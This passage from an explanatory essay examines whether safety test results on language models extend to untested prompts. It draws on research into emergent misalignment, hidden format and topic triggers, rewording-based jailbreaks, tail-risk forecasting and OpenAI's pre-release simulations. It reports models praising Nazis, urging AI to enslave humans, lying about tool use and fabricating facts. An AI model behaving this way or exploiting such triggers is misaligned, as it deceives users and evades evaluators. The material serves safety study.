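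To find out whether real labels compress, the researchers used trained classifiers as compression tools. Someone who already has the inputs and the classifier can recover all the labels from a list of corrections, and a better classifier needs a shorter list. For n labels Y on inputs X and a classifier p,

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

The left side is the complexity per label. CE is the cross-entropy, an average penalty that grows when the classifier gives the correct labels low probability. The last term accounts for the space needed to store the classifier and includes a small constant c that depends on the programming language. Labels from most of the tables tested, and from two standard image collections, compressed to well below the size that random labels would need, so the hypothesis that the labels are uniformly random can be rejected with extremely high confidence.

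An evaluator may have no idea where a model's failures are even when its verdicts are compressible. If a model is unsafe on 10,000 of a million prompts, scattered at random, its verdicts compress from a million bits to about 81,000 because failures are rare. That is decisive evidence that the verdicts were not set by a fair coin toss for each prompt, but it does not help a red team choose which prompts to test.

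Goldblum and colleagues arranged the rows of ordinary tables, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of an image and trained a vision network on them. The network generalized well, even though such tables have none of the spatial structure of a picture. A mathematical upper bound on its error, based only on the simplicity of its solution, was close to its actual test error.

They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, whereas under a uniform prior it would have stayed constant. Larger versions of the model assigned higher probability to simple sequences than smaller ones. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple sequences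 far more often than coin tosses would, and training on text strengthened this bias toward simplicity.

The paper doesn't measure safety, and number sequences are very different from sabotage or deception. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish a learner that generalizes poorly on a whole problem from one that generalizes well but fails on inputs chosen to defeat it. Their evidence concerns the first kind of failure, and red teams look for the second.

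### What happens when the preference is weaker

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already found this preference for simple functions in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, and there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, ways to label them. When the researchers set the parameters at random, the functions that came up often were all simple. But the networks might still have generalized because of some other property.

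In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing the strength of the preference for simple functions. They drew the starting parameters of a ten-layer network from a bell curve and varied the curve's width. A wider curve weakens the preference in this type of network. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it labeled them all correctly, then tested it on the other 64.

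About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the rest. Networks with the stronger preference generalized much better to simple targets than networks with the weaker one, but both did poorly on very complex targets. This is consistent with the theorems, under which all three learners would perform equally well on average across every possible target.

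The weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. It was too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. Unless the probability of each function also halves with each bit, complex functions are collectively more probable than simple ones. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias exactly counteracts this growth.

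Nobody can list the functions of a large language model in this way. Ebtekar and colleagues collect several results that suggest the same for larger networks. One is a proof that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space. They consider it an open question whether this extends to a preference for all short programs, and what it would imply for the training methods developers use.

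### A free lunch under an Occam prior

If simple functions are more probable, some forecasting rule should beat guessing. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved a theorem of this kind using a version of the *Solomonoff prior*, in which each ℓ-bit program that outputs a given string of labels adds 2^−ℓ to that string's probability. Strings with short programs therefore get most of the probability.

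The theorem concerns a learner that has seen the binary labels of all but k of the 2^n inputs of n bits. For any fixed k, if n is large enough, some rule has an expected error below 1/2 on the k unseen inputs.

If we read one of the labels as "safe", the rule in the proof forecasts "safe" for every untested input after a clean record. After any other record, it forecasts either all safe or all unsafe, whichever has the lower expected error. That error is at most 1/2, because one of the two forecasts is right on any input. After a clean record, 2^k functions remain, including "safe everywhere", whose program is so short that its prior probability stays above some fixed δ for every n. The probabilities of the others shrink toward zero as n grows, so the rule makes almost no errors after clean records. Its overall expected error is therefore at most (1 − δ)/2 plus a vanishing amount.

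Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it is weak for an evaluator because it requires the number of untested inputs to stay fixed while the number of tested inputs grows. A real test suite leaves almost all inputs untested.

Lattimore and Hutter then study a more ambitious rule, which adopts the simplest function consistent with the data, and give an example where it fails. The inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the correct label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits labels everything 0, and it is wrong on all eight unseen strings. In the same way, an evaluator who never gives a model internet access would miss that it is unsafe whenever it has access. If a coin toss had decided whether each string went into the training data, the data would probably have included strings from both halves,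 and the simplest fit would then very likely be correct. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that even the best method would do well on badly chosen data, whatever the prior.

A preference for simplicity makes some failures much less probable than others. A program needs about 1,661 bits to single out one of 10^500 prompts, but only about 17 to name one of 100,000 tokens. If each additional bit halves the probability, the rule "unsafe when the prompt contains this token" is about 2^1,644 times as probable as "unsafe on exactly this prompt". An evaluator with such a prior can mostly disregard isolated failures at arbitrary prompts and should worry about short rules that cover many prompts, especially untested ones.

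### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for "behave safely until the evaluation ends", that function would be simpler than "always behave safely" if the second took several words to write. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter, but that number can be large compared with the differences in length between the programs. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language matters for their 16 strings, but they expect the problem to disappear for more than about a thousand inputs if the programming language is a natural choice.

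Ebtekar and colleagues make a stronger version of this objection, arguing that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always design a code that gives more probable functions shorter names. The claim that simple functions are more probable therefore has no content until someone specifies the language.

Ebtekar and colleagues intend their own prior, which measures length given all the information the observer has, to avoid this problem. Someone who can download an interpreter for another language needs only a short pointer to it, so the choice of a first language matters little. They also name several philosophers who dispute the view that Solomonoff's method is the standard for good inference.

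The objection has less force for trained networks, because researchers can observe which functions occur often. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened the list of a network's outputs, and reported similar results with other measures.

### Emergent misalignment

The direct evidence about safety comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extend experiments they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks, while the original model rarely did.

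The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model graded the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. Some answers recommended illegal acts, praised Nazi ideology, or called for AI to enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

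Suppose an evaluator thinks the model under test is equally likely to be the original GPT-4o or the fine-tuned one. The evaluator's forecast for a misaligned answer to one of the eight questions is then about 10 percent. A few coding tasks would reveal which model it is, and the forecast would move to nearly 0 or nearly 20 percent. Under the uniform prior, no number of coding tasks could change the forecast for a question about ruling the world.

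The controls were models fine-tuned on secure code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, and models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None showed similar misalignment. The result for the third group led Betley and colleagues to hypothesize that the intent suggested by the training examples matters more than the code itself.

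The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The original researchers picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions the original researchers had registered in advance. They also ran the largest replication, with more than a million responses. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared how models completed them after fine-tuning on insecure and on secure code. This comparison controls for the damage that any fine-tuning can do.

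They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs. Those two had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, by Dickson, in which open models gave misaligned answers well under 1 percent of the time, but about ten times as often as before fine-tuning.

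A failed replication is nearly as useful to the argument about priors as a successful one. If fine-tuning on insecure code changes how a model writes code but not how it answers other prompts, results on some coding tasks are evidence about other coding tasks. A separate coin toss for each prompt, as under the uniform prior, would not produce that pattern either.

### Connections a tester would not have guessed

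A tester who divided prompts by topic would have put coding tasks in one group and questions about dinner parties in another, but in emergent misalignment, training on the first group can change a model's behavior on the second. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this. The paper's proposed explanation is that models can learn to be harmful on the narrow task alone, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. In a related research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers trained models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. To do this, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behavior in other domains.

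Volunteering harmful advice and complying with harmful requests are also less closely linked than one might expect. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A tester who measured only refusals would have wrongly ranked the second group as more likely to cause harm unprompted.

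The format of an answer mattered a lot, though most testers would treat it as irrelevant. Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked them to answer in the form of a Python string. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models looked almost entirely aligned on the eight questions until the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

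| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect. Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. The original work had found no emergent misalignment in this control, but GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned an educational purpose. This weakens the case for the hypothesis about intent and means that the control's clean result depended on which prompts the researchers tried.

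In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight plain questions, each sampled 100 times, but it gave some when the questions involved the sea. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with none for a road trip. An evaluator who assumed one failure rate for all prompts would have forecast a rate of about 1 in 800 from the plain questions, about 70 times lower than the rate for the fishing trip. The rates for individual questions are imprecise at this sample size, but both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave more misaligned answers to the sea-related questions than to the plain ones.

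In hindsight, the training data explain the connection to fish. But an outside evaluator often doesn't know what a model was trained on, and knowing may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

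Some of the structure may be visible inside a model before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly across questions, and that the original model's internal activity on each question partly predicts the scores after fine-tuning. Behavioral evaluations don't use that information, so their designers have to guess which prompts will produce similar behavior, and these experiments give them reason to doubt their first guess.

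### Equal scores from different computations

Two models that have learned different things can also happen to give the same answers on every test. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this limits what any evaluation of outputs can establish. Training data are usually compatible with many solutions, so networks that fit the data equally well may compute their answers in different ways and can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

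In one example, Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model they tested, at intervals during its 40 steps of training on insecure code. In one run, the model had learned all of the measured coding skill by step 8, when it showed no statistically significant misalignment. By the end of training it was strongly misaligned, with an average score 4.4 points worse on a ten-point scale than after training on secure code. A test of how often the model wrote insecure code would hardly have distinguished the step 8 copy from the final one.

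Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add a reason why training might settle on the worse of two solutions. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. Suppose solution U is simple but misaligned and solution V is complex but aligned. Let ℓ be a solution's average error per training example and λ a measure of its complexity. After n examples, a Bayesian learner's log-odds in favor of U are roughly

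(λ_V − λ_U) ln n − n(ℓ_U − ℓ_V).

The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly with the amount of data. The second penalizes U's worse fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. If V's complexity exceeds U's by 50 and U's error exceeds V's by 0.001 per example, the learner favors U until it has trained on about 670,000 examples. If the two fit the training data equally well, the second term is zero and more examples strengthen the bias toward U.

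This is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about any deployed model. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, and ordinary training may not find the solutions such a learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments on real networks. They also assume that the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. They think this is likely because human values are complex, so a simpler but dangerous substitute would fit many training sets. If the aligned solution were simpler, the same formula would favor it.

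The preference for simple functions is therefore strong evidence against the uniform prior, but it does not guarantee safety. A model could follow a simple rule such as "give harmful answers in Python strings" and still pass any test suite that never asks for a Python string.

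## Assumptions that link tested inputs to untested ones

An evaluator who rejects the uniform prior can treat test results as evidence about untested inputs, but must say what connects tested inputs to untested ones. Published evaluations mostly rely on the assumption that test inputs come from the same source as users' inputs, that inputs of the same kind lead to similar behavior, or that failures get rarer along a regular curve. Any of these assumptions can be false for a particular model. Since 2025, researchers have tested each one on real models and begun to compare forecasts with what models did after release.

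### The same source

Suppose an evaluator draws test inputs from a distribution Q, and the model will receive inputs from a distribution P in use. The same-source assumption is that Q equals P and that the evaluator draws each input independently. Under this assumption, the share of unsafe results in the test estimates the share in use, for any safety function and without a prior.

If Q and P differ, a clean test record does not limit how often a model can fail in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples, although nearly all user inputs fall there.

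Kaur works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security vendor, and mainly asks how much a clean record proves when the sources do match. The calculation compares two hypotheses about one category of harm: the model fails on a share p of prompts, or on half that share. A clean result is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of that rate by (1 − p/2)/(1 − p). The number of clean results that doubles the odds is therefore

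n = ln 2 / ln[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)].

At a harm rate of 1 percent, n is 138, and at 0.001 percent it is 138,629. For small p, n is about 1.39/p, so a harm a thousand times rarer requires a thousand times as many prompts. The choice of the safer hypothesis matters less. If the alternative is a model that never fails, doubling the odds takes 69 clean prompts at a 1 percent rate and about 69,000 at 0.001 percent.

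Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts. A clean record of that size cannot double the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. A clean run on it multiplies the odds by about 14 when p is 1 percent, and Kaur concludes that a laboratory may then claim a tenfold shift toward safety. This is correct for prompts like those in AdvBench, but extending the claim to users requires the same-source assumption, and Kaur's measurements are evidence against that assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries,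 whether similarity was measured by shared words or with a neural network. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unclear how well the benchmarks represent them.

Developers sometimes say that the assumption fails for their tests. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that its deliberately difficult prompts produce error rates "not representative of average production traffic". In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI reports results from conversational safety tests but does not believe they reflect real-world risk, because it will not deploy the model as a general chatbot. Such scores may still help compare models, but they do not estimate how often users will see a failure.

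### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can make the assumption nearly true by taking test inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company samples users' conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast for the new model.

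These inputs come from real users of the older model. People may ask a more capable model for different things, and news events or new tools also change what they ask. The sample leaves out much of the traffic, too. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excludes temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from software that calls the model directly.

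To measure how much the older source matters, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. Apart from chance, any difference between the two rates comes from the conversations. In an otherwise perfect simulation, using the older conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The same-source assumption therefore held fairly well for chats with two similar models deployed about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same when a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

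They also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Outside evaluators usually cannot get a developer's private conversations, OpenAI explains in a companion post, so a public substitute would let them run such tests. Across three models, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 percent of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better, which is more often than guessing would.

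Both the users' messages and the output of tools, such as web search results, have to match between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues found that mismatches between the two environments caused most of their largest errors, and they suspect the main reason was that the model ran on a different technical pipeline. OpenAI can fix a pipeline difference more easily than it can predict what future users will ask.

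### Inputs of the same kind

Evaluators often have no sample of future inputs, so they choose examples from each category and assume the rest of the category is similar. In 1991, Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre published a theory of software testing in which the tester writes down such assumptions as hypotheses that, if true, would make a finite set of tests sufficient.

Their *uniformity hypothesis* concerns a set D of inputs. If the program is correct on one input in D, it is correct on all of them:

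(correct on some x in D) ⇒ (correct on every x in D).

Their *regularity hypothesis* concerns size. If the program is correct on every input up to size k, it is correct on inputs of every size:

(correct on every x with size(x) ≤ k) ⇒ (correct on every x).

Suppose a program sorts lists. A tester who accepts uniformity for lists already in order needs to test only one of them. If the tester also accepts regularity with k = 4, they test every kind of list with up to four items and infer that longer lists will work too. If the hypotheses are true, passing the tests proves the program correct. But if the program has a special routine for lists of more than a thousand items, the regularity hypothesis may be false, and the tests would not reveal it.

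For a language model, D might be all requests for help with a particular crime, and size might be the length of a conversation. A software tester can often choose the sets by reading the specification or the code, which show where the program should follow a different rule. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs has to guess the sets, and few would have expected that asking for a Python string could matter.

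Strict uniformity fails even if D contains a single prompt, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

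A weaker version of the assumption allows for chance and requires only that failure rates within a category rise and fall together across models. OpenAI relies on something like this when it tests new models on hard prompts that made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses these results in system cards and launch decisions. If the weaker version is true, a model that does worse on the hard prompts in a category should do worse on that category in ordinary use.

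Williams and colleagues checked this for nine categories of disallowed content across three successive releases, which gives 27 changes. Results on the hard prompts correctly predicted whether misbehavior in real use would rise or fall for 16 of the 27 changes, including 7 of the 13 in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction for 20 of the 27, including 12 of the 13 larger changes.

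Three of the six misses among those 13 were in the extremism category, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on the hard prompts, so the prompts could not indicate any change. Without those three misses, the record is 7 out of 10. But the extremism results matter because they are effectively clean test records, and real use still changed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies while the failure rate on the hard prompts stayed at 0.0 percent. In the category of help with violent wrongdoing, the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while failures on the hard prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent.

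### Rewording a question

A category is a broad grouping, so one might expect similarity to hold better among different wordings of one question. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Here are the results for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

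| Model | Original question | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

For two of the models, the most harmful version asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". An evaluator who sampled a hundred answers to the original question would almost certainly have seen no harmful ones from any of the three models. The table shows the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would change the rate less. All three models are also small. But Angell and colleagues found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many questions. They conclude that an estimate for one wording poorly predicts how the model will behave in use.

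Estimating such small probabilities by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers. Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling* instead. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x) rather than 1, where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. A harmful answer that the alteration made 100,000 times as likely counts as 1/100,000. The average over all sampled answers estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

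In their tests, this matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The smallest estimates are the hardest to check, because ordinary sampling finds nothing to compare them with. The researchers did confirm that the unaltered models soon gave harmful answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates. The method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts cannot use it.

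Larger changes in form can have similar effects. Kaur cites published attacks that get around refusals by putting a request in the past tense, another language, code or a role-play. Kaur therefore distinguishes refusing particular wordings of a request from avoiding a kind of harm however it is requested, and recommends that evaluators report how consistently a model responds to versions of a request that have the same meaning.

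Testing several wordings of each question provides less independent evidence the more similar their results are. If ten wordings always got the same verdict, testing all ten would provide no more evidence than testing one. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings per question and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. An evaluator who assumes strong similarity to extend a result to untested wordings therefore cannot also count every tested wording as separate evidence.

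The same problem arises with repeated runs. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. Kaur points out that the card does not report what fraction of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to the users who receive them.

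### A curve for rare failures

Even if evaluators draw test inputs from the right source, they can run far fewer than users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict from a small sample how likely the worst of many inputs is to produce an unwanted behavior. It uses each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behavior. A simple count of failures doesn't show that an input with only safe answers so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand.

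Their tail-shape assumption concerns the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. For large n, the assumption is that

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−c),

where C and c are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in n therefore divides −ln p(n) by the same number. The forecast takes six steps.

1. Draw a sample of m queries, for example 1,000.
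2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each, by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share S of sampled queries that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
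6. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending that pattern gives a forecast of 10^−1.5, or about 3 percent, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−0.75, or about 18 percent, for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but the measured probabilities would show that a serious failure was likely at a larger scale.

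The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type. For this type, the line in step 5 is approximately straight when the scores are high enough. A sample of a few hundred may not include scores that high, and a line fitted to only ten points is sensitive to chance.

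A hidden trigger would be a bigger problem. If one query in 50,000 contains a feature that makes the model fail every time, a sample of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores contain no evidence of the trigger. But 100,000 queries in use have an 86 percent chance of including at least one. The method can predict failures only if some tested queries come measurably close to failing in the same way.

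### How accurate the tail forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers randomly split the queries into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments, so the same-source assumption was true by design and the errors measure how well the curve itself worked. In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often a model chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions.

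The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts missed. The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all sampled queries instead of a line to the ten highest scores.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
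| Chance of at least one such answer in the whole deployment | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The tail method was clearly better, but an error factor of 50 is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the rest must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. A model rarely produces one exact sentence, so most of the probabilities were tiny and even these misses were small in absolute terms. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

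Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that was closer to a real evaluator's problem. They sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. They forecast whether any query in a larger set would elicit that information more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases. The forecasts were less useful for deciding which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was more often better.

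The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, so the line would have to stay straight for twice as many powers of ten as in their experiments. They also noticed that the forecasts in the experiment with two attack models tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

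Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with better measurements. If a share s of queries has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. They estimated s from 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases among the rest, with good results. But they assigned the rewordings to the two groups at random, and each request had 25 versions, so the chance that a given request had no version in the first group was 0.7^25, or about 0.01 percent. The forecasts therefore covered new wordings of requests already tested, and the good results do not show that the method works for new kinds of requests.

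A method can avoid making an assumption about the tail, but its result is then much narrower. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, criticize both methods for giving estimates without guarantees. Their method searches the possible answers to one fixed prompt for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, no matter how many harmful answers the search misses. It is therefore a lower bound on the danger of that prompt, but it cannot prove that the prompt is safe, and it gives no information about any other prompt.

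### Forecasts compared with released models

OpenAI's replayed conversations allow a more direct check, because the company can measure the same behaviors after release. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made all the forecasts they report without having seen the results, but made some of them after the release. The categories of misaligned behavior come from a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll.

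OpenAI reports that forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by a median factor of 1.5. Forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
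|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a large drop, but the rate more than tripled. Forecasts for five of the 20 categories were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

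Williams and colleagues had also registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the guess that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation scored better than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

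The comparison used the same automated graders to measure misbehavior in the simulation and in real use, so if they miss some kind of deception, both rates will be too low and will still agree. Only OpenAI can repeat the comparison, because the conversations are private.

Replayed conversations can also reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's deployment, their automated audit found it. This would have given OpenAI a warning before release. However, this is a single case, and the behavior was fairly common.

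Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live systems. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a judge model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it mistakenly chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without this access and 49.5 percent with it, close to chance. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the published results do not include observed rates for GPT-5.5.

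OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations in which misbehavior is likely and then correct for the skewed sample. An evaluator would need to know which conversations those are, but a new model may fail in conversations where no earlier model did.

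## Assumptions about elicitation and capability

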